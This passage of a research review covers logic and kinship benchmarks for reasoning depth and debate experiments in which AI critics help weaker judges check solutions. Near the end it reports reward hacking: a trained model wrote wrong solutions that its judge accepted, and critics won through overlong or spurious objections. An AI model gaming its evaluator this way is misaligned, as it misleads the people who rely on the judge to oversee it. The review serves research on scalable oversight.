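A recursive function generates the tree from the top. Given a statement and a depth *N*, it writes one rule that concludes the statement, usually with two or three conditions. It then calls itself on each condition, giving one of them depth *N* − 1 and the others a random depth of at most *N* − 1. When the depth reaches zero, the statement becomes a fact. The rules are never circular, and each kind of statement has only one rule that can establish it, so there are no alternative proofs.

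Each program comes with a second query that has no proof. To create it, the generator copies the facts for a new set of individuals and alters one of the copied facts. For example, Alice's colleague Ben might have all the same credentials as she does, except that the identity check on file is for someone else. Ben's query uses the same rules as Alice's but fails because of that one fact.

This is close to ideal for measuring a critic's errors. The experimenter knows which fact is missing, and no other route can make up for it, so exactly one statement is false at each level on the way down to it. Every challenge by the critic is therefore clearly right or wrong. By contrast, an unprovable statement in RuleTaker may fail in several places, which makes the critic's task easier by an amount that varies from problem to problem.

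ProLong's depth label can overstate how deep a debate must go to reach the altered fact, because the label comes from the longest branch and the altered fact can be at the end of any branch. If Ben's identity check is missing, a debate has to descend four levels to reach the gap, but if the training record is missing, the critic can point to it at the first level. Both problems are labeled 4. Anyone who uses ProLong to study compounding should record the depth of the altered fact separately, or choose its position deliberately.

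The benchmark has 100 programs at every even depth from 0 to 22, with two queries each, for a total of 2,400 queries. A median program has 95 rules and 268 facts at depth 10, and about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts at depth 22, or about 62,000 tokens. A standard Prolog interpreter checks even the largest in about half a second. Deeper programs are also much longer, so a model could fail on them because of their length alone. To keep the text the same while varying the depth of the question, Al-Negheimish and colleagues made a second set of 50 programs, each with queries at depths 0 to 10.

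### Family relations

Kinship problems differ from all of these in that the rules are not in the text. A reader has to know already that a father's father is a grandfather. Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, built the standard benchmark of this type. (This is a different Sinha from the one who tested models on running totals.)

The generator first creates a family of parents, children and spouses, and works out the other relations among them. It then picks two people, hides the relation between them, and replaces it with two relations through a third person that together imply it. It replaces one of the new relations in the same way, and repeats this until a chain of *k* stated relations connects the two people and implies the hidden one. The benchmark tests chains of two to ten relations.

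Each replacement uses a composition table with 16 entries. These ten include all that the examples below need:

| First link | Second link | Result |
|---|---|---|
| child | child | grandchild |
| child | sibling | child |
| grandchild | sibling | grandchild |
| sibling | child | niece or nephew |
| parent | parent | grandparent |
| sibling | parent | parent |
| parent | child | sibling |
| spouse | child | child |
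| spouse | parent | parent-in-law |
| child | grandparent | parent |

The second row, for instance, means that the sibling of someone's child is that person's child. The direction of the links is easy to get wrong. *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022) reproduces the table but explains one of its symbols backwards. Read that way, the rule that my sister's mother is my mother would make every aunt a mother. A solver with the same mistake would mislabel many of the claims in a debate.

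Sinha and colleagues turned the links into stories by paying crowd workers to write short passages, each covering a chain of up to three links. They collected 6,016 passages. Software replaces the names and joins passages into longer stories. In one example, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett, then phones his brother Boyd, who has been to a baseball game with his son Jim. The reader has to work out how Brett and Jim are related.

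These passages add a second source of error, because a model can misread a link as well as combine links incorrectly. Models in 2019 had more trouble with reading. When the training and test stories used the same passages, models that read the text did about as well as one that received the family graph directly. To measure the error rate for inference alone, an experimenter should state each link in fixed wording.

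### The same chain at different depths

Suppose the story also mentions that Jim has a sister, Kate. Four links now connect Brett to Kate, and she is his granddaughter. A debater can argue for this by adding one link at a time:

```
Kate is Brett's granddaughter
├── Jim is Brett's grandson
│   ├── Boyd is Brett's son
│   │   ├── Frank is Brett's son       stated
│   │   └── Boyd is Frank's brother    stated
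│   └── Jim is Boyd's son              stated
└── Kate is Jim's sister               stated
```

Alternatively, the debater can split the chain at Boyd, who is in the middle:

```
Kate is Brett's granddaughter
├── Boyd is Brett's son
│   ├── Frank is Brett's son           stated
│   └── Boyd is Frank's brother        stated
└── Kate is Boyd's daughter
    ├── Jim is Boyd's son              stated
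    └── Kate is Jim's sister           stated
```

Both trees use the same four facts and three applications of the table, but the first is three levels deep and the second only two. With eight links, the first would be seven levels deep and the second three, provided the table covers every combination that the split requires. Kinship chains are therefore especially useful for studying compounding, because an experimenter can keep the story, question and answer fixed and vary only the argument depth. This is hard to do with ProLong, where the rules determine how each claim breaks down.

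There are five ways to combine four links in sequence, but only the two above work for Brett and Kate. The other three reach a step where Jim or Kate is Frank's nephew or niece, and the table has no entry that leads from there to the answer.

Some intermediate relations have no name in CLUTRR. Suppose a story connects Jim to his father Boyd, Boyd to his brother Frank, Frank to his son Tom, and Tom to his grandfather Brett. The answer is that Brett is Jim's grandfather. Combining the links from Jim's end fails at Tom, who is Jim's cousin, because CLUTRR has no cousin relation. Splitting the chain at Frank fails as well, because the table has no entry for an uncle's father. The only order that works starts from Brett's end and takes three levels. An experimenter therefore has to test the possible groupings with a program and keep only the chains that allow every depth being compared.

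Extra facts can undo this control. CLUTRR can add three kinds of noise to a story. The first is facts about a separate family, and the second is facts that branch off from one end of the chain and lead nowhere. Neither affects the structure. The third kind adds a detour between two people on the chain. If the story also includes the fact that Brett's wife Carol is Boyd's mother, then "Boyd is Brett's son" has a second proof that bypasses Frank. A debater who gets Frank's relations wrong can still reach the right answer, so the mistake no longer has the effects expected from the original tree.

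### Ambiguous relatives

Sinha and colleagues chose the table's rules to avoid ambiguity, but everyday kinship terms are sometimes ambiguous. The table treats a parent's child as a sibling, but "my mother's daughter" may be me. The stories avoid this problem by giving every person a different name, so if Ann's mother has a daughter called Beth, Beth is not Ann. In a debate, both sides and the judge would need to know this convention, or a debater could win an argument over wording.

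Other entries depend on unstated assumptions about the family. My child's grandmother may be my mother or my mother-in-law, yet the table lists only "parent". As a result, the answer can depend on the order in which relations are combined, as with a woman's husband's son's grandmother. Starting from the left, her husband's son is her son, and her son's grandmother is her mother. Starting from the right, the son's grandmother is her husband's mother, who is her mother-in-law. These answers contradict each other even though every step follows the table.

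Such conflicts do occur in the benchmark. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) presents a system that, when given the family graph, answers every CLUTRR question correctly except for nine short stories in which the benchmark's own rules lead to two different relations. Nine stories hardly affect an average score, but they cause more trouble in a debate, because both debaters could defend their answers with valid steps, and the experimenter would record an error by whichever one disagreed with the label. Experimenters can prevent this by computing the answer under every possible grouping and discarding any story that gives more than one answer.

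### What the datasets provide

No single dataset has everything a study of error compounding needs. ProLong has the greatest depth and the clearest errors, ProofWriter has the most complete record of alternative proofs, and CLUTRR makes it easiest to vary argument depth while keeping the problem fixed. The depth ranges below are not directly comparable because some are measured in proof levels and others in steps or links.

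| Dataset | Final label | Gold proof | Step labels | Depth range | Branching | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | True or false, closed world | Computed during generation | Depth of every conclusion | 0–5 levels | One or two conditions per rule; left to chance | Unused random facts and rules |
| ProofWriter | True or false; also unknown in the open-world version | All proofs | Intermediate conclusions in every proof | 0–5 levels for questions, up to 10 for other conclusions | As in RuleTaker | As in RuleTaker |
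| PrOntoQA | True or false, each with a proof | One | Program grades each step a model writes | 1, 3 or 5 steps | None | One planted sentence, plus unused categories |
| FLD and FLD×2 | Proved, disproved or unknown | The sampled tree | Intermediate conclusions | Up to 8 steps | Set by the user | Near misses; FLD also adds facts from a second proof |
| ProLong | Provable or not | One, recoverable by running the program | Truth of every subclaim, and the altered fact | Even depths, 0–22 levels | Usually two or three conditions per rule | Facts that belong to the other query |
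| CLUTRR | A family relation | The chain of stated links | Intermediate relations, computed from the table | 2–10 links | Two subclaims per claim; several groupings | Three optional kinds |

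## Stated depth and the steps a problem requires

The depth label on a generated problem usually describes a single proof. If that proof has five steps, then five steps are enough to reach the conclusion, but a reasoner may not need those five, because the premises may also allow a shorter proof or several proofs with no step in common. Juran and colleagues audited eight datasets to find out how much of the stated depth a solver has to work through.

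A mismatch between a problem's stated depth and the number of steps it requires affects any measurement of errors in a debate. If a problem is labeled as five steps deep but requires only two, spreading a model's errors over five steps underestimates its error rate per step. An experimenter might also plant a false claim at one of the optional steps, and the defender could then argue for the answer without using that step.

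### When a step is mandatory

A step here means one application of one rule to particular premises. A program can find all the mandatory steps by constructing one proof and checking each of its steps to see whether the goal is still provable without it. The length of the shortest proof is a separate quantity and can be counted in levels or in steps.

Both quantities depend on which inference rules the reasoner may use. Bo's three steps are all mandatory only if the reasoner must apply the listed rules one at a time. Suppose it may also merge two rules when the conclusion of one is exactly the condition of the other. It can then combine "rough and quiet things are kind" and "kind things are green" into "rough and quiet things are green", and reach the answer without showing that Bo is kind. This proof also has three steps, but it shares only the step to "rough" with the original, so the number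 of mandatory steps drops from three to one.

Juran and colleagues give an example in which the premises are *a*, *a→b*, *b→c*, *c→d*, *d→e* and *e→f*, and the goal is *f*. The generator's proof derives *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* in turn, which takes five steps. If the reasoner may merge implications, the goal has 42 minimal proofs (proofs with nothing superfluous in them), and no step belongs to all 42.

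The number 42 comes from counting groupings, as with the kinship chains. With the six premises in a row, each step combines two neighbours into one statement, so reaching a single statement always takes five steps, and there are 42 ways to bracket six items. With only *a*, *a→b* and *b→c*, there are two ways. The reasoner can derive *b* and then *c*, or merge the implications into *a→c* and apply that to *a*. Both proofs have two steps, but they have no step in common. The label "five" is therefore correct as the length of the shortest proof of *f*, but it doesn't identify five specific steps that every solver must take.

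Adding rules can lower the number of mandatory steps but never raise it. Every old proof remains valid under the larger set of rules, so optional steps stay optional. A new proof may avoid a step that was mandatory, so a finding that a step is mandatory holds only for the stated rules. When Juran and colleagues added rules that fuse two steps into one, the average number of mandatory steps in their own problems fell from 11.1 to 8.7, although the ranking of the problems stayed largely the same. Nobody has a list of the rules that a language model follows, so these counts describe the problem and only approximate what the model does.

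A problem without mandatory steps isn't necessarily easy, since its only proofs could be two ten-step proofs with no step in common. Juran and colleagues call a problem *re-routed* if its proofs share no step but use the same premises, as in the chain from *a* to *f*. They call it *over-determined* if separate sets of premises are each enough to prove the conclusion. Bo's problem would be over-determined if the list also contained "Bo is small", "small things are noisy" and "noisy things are green".

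Over-determination is the more serious problem for a debate. If the experimenter deletes a premise from the re-routed chain, *f* is no longer provable and its defender has to assert something false, though the experimenter can't predict which intermediate claims will come up. If the experimenter deletes "Bo is cold" from the over-determined problem, Bo is still green, so the claim that was meant to be false is true.

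### What the audit found

The table gives averages for the three datasets that differ most, along with problems that Juran and colleagues built themselves.

| Problems | Stated depth | Fewest levels | Fewest steps | Mandatory steps | Share with no mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| ZebraLogic, single cells | none | 2.79 | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |
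| Certified problems | 13.31 steps | 7.44 | 13.31 | 13.31 | 0% |

ProofWriter's stated depths match the levels its problems require, as expected, because its labels already refer to the shallowest proof. The audit also shows that nearly all of the steps are mandatory, so the questions for which Tafjord and colleagues found thousands of proofs must be rare, or the proofs must overlap heavily. In the table, proofs with five levels average 5.05 steps, so they hardly branch, and a claim usually rests on one derived statement and perhaps some facts from the list. This is a weakness in debate experiments, because a critic who can look up the facts has little left to choose between.

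In FLD×2, a depth-5 problem has only about two mandatory steps. Part of the gap arises because FLD×2 counts applying a general statement to an individual as a separate step. Without those steps, the stated depth averages 4.35. The rest arises because Morishita and colleagues deliberately included compound rules such as syllogism, which does the merging described above, and about half of the depth-5 problems have a real shortcut. The result holds under FLD×2's own rules, and adding contraposition lowers the number of mandatory steps from 2.08 to 1.37. However, the audit had to leave out about a third of depth-5 problems, mainly because their proofs make temporary assumptions.

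ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles whose clues determine, for example, who lives in which house and keeps which pet. Of the 400 cells audited, 71% had no mandatory step. Completing the whole grid requires every clue, but a solver can usually fill a given cell in several ways. Only 6% of cells were over-determined, so the clues that determine a cell are mostly fixed, even when the order of reasoning can vary.

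A proof can pass verification and still include more work than the problem requires. A theorem prover checked the labels and proofs in ProverQA, another set of logic problems. Juran and colleagues found that fewer premises than the proof cited were enough in 8% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. A fourth-order question might ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake being moved and saw one another watching, that one event is enough to answer the question. In the benchmark Hi-ToM, only 2.5% of fourth-order questions depended on four different events.

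On new questions that do depend on a different event for each layer, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92.0% at first order to 32.5% at fourth, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 69.5% to 16.0%. Both models are from 2026 and answered without special prompting. GPT-6 Sol did slightly better at fifth order (36.0%), perhaps because the answer is then one of the earliest locations in the story, which a model might name for the wrong reason. If so, even these carefully checked questions contain a new shortcut.

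### Building problems without shortcuts

The obvious remedy, generating many problems and keeping those in which every step is required, works poorly for deep problems. Only 5% of propositional problems with 30 planned steps qualified.

Juran and colleagues instead avoid shortcuts during construction. Their program works backward from the goal, choosing a rule that yields the goal, then rules that yield that rule's premises, and so on. Before adding a rule, it checks a list of patterns known to create shortcuts, and if the rule would complete one of them, it picks a different rule. When the proof is finished, the program fills in the content, adds distractors and tests every planned step. If it finds a way around a step, it discards the problem and adds the responsible pattern to the list. For propositional logic, the starting list has six patterns, and the program succeeds on 99–100% of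 requests for problems of 20 to 60 steps. Each finished problem comes with a certificate, which a checker that shares no code with the program can verify.

One forbidden pattern is a fact that comes from applying one implication and goes straight into another, because merging the two implications bypasses it. The plain chain from *a* to *f* can therefore never appear among the certified problems if merging is allowed. Here is one that can, from the paper:

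```
Kenji is calm
├── Nora is happy or Kenji is calm                      stated
└── Nora is not happy
    └── Nora is not happy and Bob is tired
        ├── Tara does not drink tea
        │   ├── if Tara drinks tea, Grace is busy       stated
        │   └── Grace is not busy                       stated
        └── if Tara does not drink tea, then
            Nora is not happy and Bob is tired
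            ├── Jonas studies law                       stated
            └── if Jonas studies law, then the
                whole statement above is true           stated
```

This is the only minimal proof, and all five of its steps are mandatory, but this again depends on which inference rules are allowed. Contraposition would turn the sentence about tea into "if Grace is not busy, Tara does not drink tea", which gives a second way to reach the same fact about Tara.

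Juran and colleagues generated 600 such problems, each with between 1 and 20 mandatory steps, and tested models on them. Given some premises and a hypothesis, the model had to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither. The table shows accuracy on the 407 problems where the hypothesis either follows from the premises or contradicts them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, and the other two models are from 2026.

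| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

gpt-oss-120b scores 10%, far below the one-third expected from guessing among three answers. It typically answers "neither" and reports that a premise is missing. In every such error the researchers traced by hand, the premise was in the text. This pattern resembles the fatal-error model, but a constant error rate per step doesn't fit the figures. If we use the midpoint of each range of step counts, the low-effort results imply an error rate per step of about 6% on the shortest problems, 15% on the next group and 18% on problems with 8 to 12 steps.

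Longer problems also have more premises, which could explain part of the increase. But the number of premises doesn't explain all of the decline in accuracy. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy still fell from 58% on problems of up to 7 steps to 17% on problems of 13 or more.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no mistakes on these problems, which shows that they are solvable as written but also means that they can't be used to study how its errors compound. Experimenters have to match the depth of the problems to the participants, and a set that suited last year's models may be too easy for current ones.

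### The drift towards "unprovable"

ProLong goes much deeper. Al-Negheimish and colleagues used it to test eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. All were nearly perfect on the shallowest problems. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until about depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate through depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and ended near the chance level of 50% at depth 22. Most of the others, which included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and three Qwen models, were approaching chance soon after depth 10. Stronger models have come out since, so these depths reflect what models could do in spring 2026 more than any lasting limit.

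Accuracy near 50% suggests guessing, but that is not what most of these models were doing. As the problems got deeper, they increasingly answered that the query was unprovable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. (The two Qwen3.5 models had a different problem and often ran out of tokens before answering.)

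Overall accuracy can't distinguish a model that answers "unprovable" after an error from one that guesses. Suppose the first model makes an error with probability *e* at each of *d* steps. It gets provable queries right with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*d*</sup> and unprovable ones every time. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − *e*)<sup>*d*</sup>, the same as for a model that guesses after an error. The difference appears only when provable and unprovable queries are scored separately.

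Many of the correct rejections were also poorly justified. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 queries at depth 22, but its reasoning summaries identified the altered fact in only 34 of those cases. In 21 others, the summaries attributed the rejection to facts that were provable, and the rest gave a vague explanation or none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the right fact in only 11% of its correct rejections. GPT-5.5 sorted the explanations, and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand. In a debate, the critic has to locate the flaw, so a model's accuracy at saying "unprovable" may greatly overstate how good a critic it would be.

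### Depth or length?

In ProLong's main set, depth and length are almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.97), and in a first regression on four of the models, length accounted for nearly all of the decline.

The second set of 50 programs separates depth from length, because queries at different depths share the same program. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models on it. The table compares the four models' average accuracy on the original problems, where length grows with depth, and on the shared programs, where the median length is 2,604 tokens at every depth.

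| Depth of query | Original: tokens | Original: accuracy | Shared programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

At depth 0, the model only has to check whether a fact is in the program. Even so, accuracy fell by nearly 14 percentage points when the program was longer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in older models. With exam questions padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 questions word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

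Suppose each extra level removes the same share of the accuracy above chance (50%). On the original problems, this margin shrinks from 49.1 to 19.8 points over ten levels, a loss of about 8.7% per level. On the shared programs, it shrinks from 35.5 to 18.3 points, or about 6.4% per level. Roughly a quarter of the apparent effect of depth was therefore due to length. This estimate is rough, because the difference between the two rates would be only about one and a half standard errors even if all the answers were independent.

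Holding length constant also changes the shape of the decline. On the original problems, the loss is below 1% per level up to depth 4 and nearly 14% per level after that. With length held constant, it is about 6.5% per level in both ranges, although the figures for individual depths vary a lot. Much of the apparent rise in the step error rate on the original problems could therefore come from longer text rather than from early errors causing later ones.

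Depth also matters outside logic problems. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), a benchmark of software repair tasks, greater depth means a longer series of dependent repairs. Nine models averaged 83.4% at depth 1 and 23.1% at depth 8. The drop was still 58.4 points among runs that used 40,000 to 80,000 tokens of context per step.

*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for questions about long natural documents, scores were 1.60 points lower at the 75th percentile of reasoning depth than at the 25th, about the same as the corresponding difference for length (1.66 points). These are correlations, and the depth labels are uncertain because the two models that reconstructed the reasoning behind each answer agreed on its depth in only 65.6% of cases.

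### The wording of the rules

Ambiguous wording can increase with depth, as well as length. In FLD×2, longer proofs more often involve a general statement, which the dataset usually words with "some" or "something". A sentence beginning "Something that is cold" may be meant to cover all cold things, but is easily read as being about only one. At the same stated depth, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy is 20 to 40 points lower on problems with a general statement than on those without one.

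Juran and colleagues tested this explanation on 161 problems by changing only the quantifier, for example from "something" to "everything". Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss-120b and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The evidence is borderline for each model, and answers to the unchanged prompts varied about as much from day to day, so the comparison uses only answers from the same day. Ambiguous wording seems to account for some of the errors, but clearly not most of them.

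Wording had a much larger effect on older models in Blocksworld, a set of planning puzzles about stacking blocks. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the familiar words, and the audit confirmed that the puzzles are otherwise identical, with the same plan lengths and unavoidable actions. Models from before OpenAI's o1 scored up to 62.6% on the familiar version and less than 5% on the renamed one. If the wording of a debate problem changes with depth, an experimenter could mistake difficulty with the wording for error compounding.

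### Levels and steps

ProLong's depth counts the levels of a branching tree, while the depth of a certified problem is its number of steps, so the two can't be plotted on the same axis. At depth 10, proving the query takes all 95 rules of a median program, so the loss of 8.7% per level on the original problems is only about 1% per step. The certified problems in the accuracy table stop at 20 steps, so even the longest has fewer steps than a typical ProLong problem of depth 6, which has 23 rules.

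The difference grows quickly from there. A depth-20 program has about 1,820 rules. If a single error always led GPT-5.5 to answer "unprovable", its 67% accuracy at that depth would mean roughly one error in 1,700 steps. Falling to chance accuracy at depth 10 is therefore a very different failure from falling to chance at 13 certified steps.

(Other papers use still other units. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, include the dead ends that a proof search runs into before it succeeds, so their depth measures the work of finding a proof as well as its length.)

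Levels are the more useful unit for a debate that follows one path. A model working alone on the median depth-10 query has to get all 95 steps right, but a critic makes at most ten choices on the way down. The number of choices can't be worked out from the number of certified steps. The certified problems in the audit average 13.31 steps but 7.44 levels, and Kenji's problem has five steps on four levels. An experimenter needs to record the number of steps and the number of levels.

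## What debate experiments on checkable tasks have found

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment in which two models debate problems of controlled proof depth before a judge, with every step labeled true or false. The closest experiments have only part of this design. In some, models debate logic, code or mathematics problems before a judge, and a program can check the final answer, but the steps have no labels. In another, a program can check several intermediate answers per puzzle, but the models discuss them and vote, without a judge.

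### Debates about short proofs

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate, consultancy and unaided judging on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B). All of these models are now far behind the best ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

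The logic task was PrOntoQA, which uses chains of invented categories. Each question came with a correct proof and a copy in which the researchers had swapped "is" and "is not", and each debater defended one of them. The length of the proof may matter very little when the false answer is made like this. If the problem states that Fae is a cat and the false copy begins "Fae is not a cat", the opponent can refute it at the first line, however many steps follow.

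The paper presents the PrOntoQA scores only in a chart. Its statistical tests pool PrOntoQA with four other tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters, covering general knowledge, graduate-level science, common misconceptions and school mathematics. Across the five tasks, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, although the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate had less of an advantage over the judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (*p* = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so their arguments could add little to what it already knew.

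Kenton and colleagues (2024) also read 12 PrOntoQA debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, and in the other, the honest debater had argued badly. The losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw, but the judge failed to use it.

The simple formula for a one-path debate predicts the opposite, that the critic's errors matter far more than the judge's. The difference probably comes from the format, since the formula assumes that the judge checks one claim at the bottom of the tree, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had to weigh two complete chains of reasoning. Twelve mistaken verdicts also can't provide an error rate, because they leave out the steps that the judge got right.

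*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes PrOntoQA debates between models of many strengths. Performance depended on the strength of both the debaters and the judge. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, performance mostly stayed the same as strength changed. These experiments varied the models but not the length of the proofs.

### When a critic helps the judge

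Elasky and colleagues used newer models and a fairer baseline. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it, so the two debaters don't always take opposite sides. Both then speak in two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Consultancy works the same way but without the critic.

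The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge could see the problem and the solution, so the critic had no private evidence to reveal.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. If a model solves 74% of problems and the judge approves everything, the judge is right 74% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.42 because it never catches a wrong solution.

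The last column of the table shows how often the judge worked through the evidence itself before reaching a correct verdict, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
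| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (*p* = 0.23) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (*p* = 0.93) | 67% → 53% |

Where debate helped, it mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. On the first three pairs, judges' approval rate for incorrect solutions was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower after debate than after consultancy, and they rejected correct solutions about as often. Adding a second consultant did not produce the same benefit in the coding experiments, so the extra computation doesn't explain the benefit.

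According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was clearly better at this than the judge, and the judge's score after debate came within three points of the critic's. As critics, gpt-oss-120B was slightly worse than its judge, and Qwen3.5-35B was only 0.7 points better. The judges in these two pairs also tended to summarize the critic's objection as testimony instead of checking it.

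Every debater in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two that made no difference, so this advantage alone was not enough for a critic to help.

This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic lacked a lead and the judge stopped checking, so it is unclear whether either problem alone would have cancelled the benefit. The larger Qwen pair's gain also depends on the prompt, falling from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler one. All the judges were models, and people may respond differently, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found.

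A judge that sees only one side may also be too easily convinced by a long argument. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weak judges such as Qwen3-8B approved more answers when they could read the reasoning, and that some approved nearly every answer on a set of school mathematics problems. In one example, the reasoning starts by assigning the Green Day song "21 Guns" to the wrong album, then continues consistently. This could make deep proofs especially hard to judge, because a single bad step in a thirty-step proof may be surrounded by 29 valid ones, compared with only two in a three-step proof.

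### Extra speeches

Additional speeches had little effect on verdicts in these experiments. On the three pairs where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that judges reached the same verdict on 94–99% of solutions whether they read the full debate or only the opening statements. Kenton and colleagues (2024) saw no significant change when they reduced their debates from three rounds to one. This is unsurprising on PrOntoQA, where proofs have at most five steps and debaters had 150 words per turn, so they could easily fit the whole proof into their first speech.

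Later speeches may be more useful if the models can learn to use them. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge read only the solution, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. In this study, adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic made up for a weaker judge.

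The critic also needed a length limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and came to win almost every game, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues (2026) describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

A word limit could become a problem in deeper arguments. A critic can point out in a few words that a fact is missing from a list, but needs many more to explain why a conclusion twelve steps away depends on that fact. An experiment that varies depth under a fixed limit might therefore measure how well critics compress objections as well as how well they find them.

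### Knights, knaves and spies

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, come closest to recording errors step by step. Their experiment is a multi-agent discussion, despite its title. The models solve puzzles about people who are knights, knaves or spies. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. Here is a small example from their prompt:

- Violet: "Among all players, the number of spies is odd."
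- Uma: "Violet is lying."
- Xavier: "Among Violet and I, there is exactly one knave."
- Hint: there is exactly one spy.

The hint makes Violet's statement true, so she is not the knave, and Uma, who contradicts her, is lying. If Xavier were telling the truth, he would be the knave, but knaves never tell the truth. He is therefore lying, so he is neither the knight nor the knave and must be the spy. That leaves Violet as the knight and Uma as the knave.

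In the experiment, three models of differing ability each assigned a role to every player. They then debated one player's role at a time and revised their answers. At the end they voted on each role, and GPT-5 decided any role for which no answer had a majority. Wu and colleagues could see which answers changed at each stage and, because the true roles are known, whether each change was an improvement.

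A team gets credit for a puzzle only if every role is right, so the *n*th root of the share of *n*-player puzzles solved gives an implied success rate per player. The table shows this rate, calculated here from the published accuracies, for the team's vote and for the average individual agent, before and after discussion.

| Players | Vote: puzzles solved | Vote: rate per player | Average agent: puzzles solved | Average agent: rate per player |
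|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.33% → 69.33% | 0.65 → 0.91 | 35.33% → 77.11% | 0.77 → 0.94 |
| 6 | 6.00% → 46.67% | 0.63 → 0.88 | 27.11% → 55.56% | 0.80 → 0.91 |
| 8 | 3.33% → 36.00% | 0.65 → 0.88 | 22.66% → 44.89% | 0.83 → 0.90 |

The figures for individual agents don't support the fatal-error model, because their implied chance of getting each role right before discussion rises with the size of the puzzle, from 77% to 83%. The team votes alone would fit the model well, with a fixed chance per role of 64% before discussion and about 90% afterwards.

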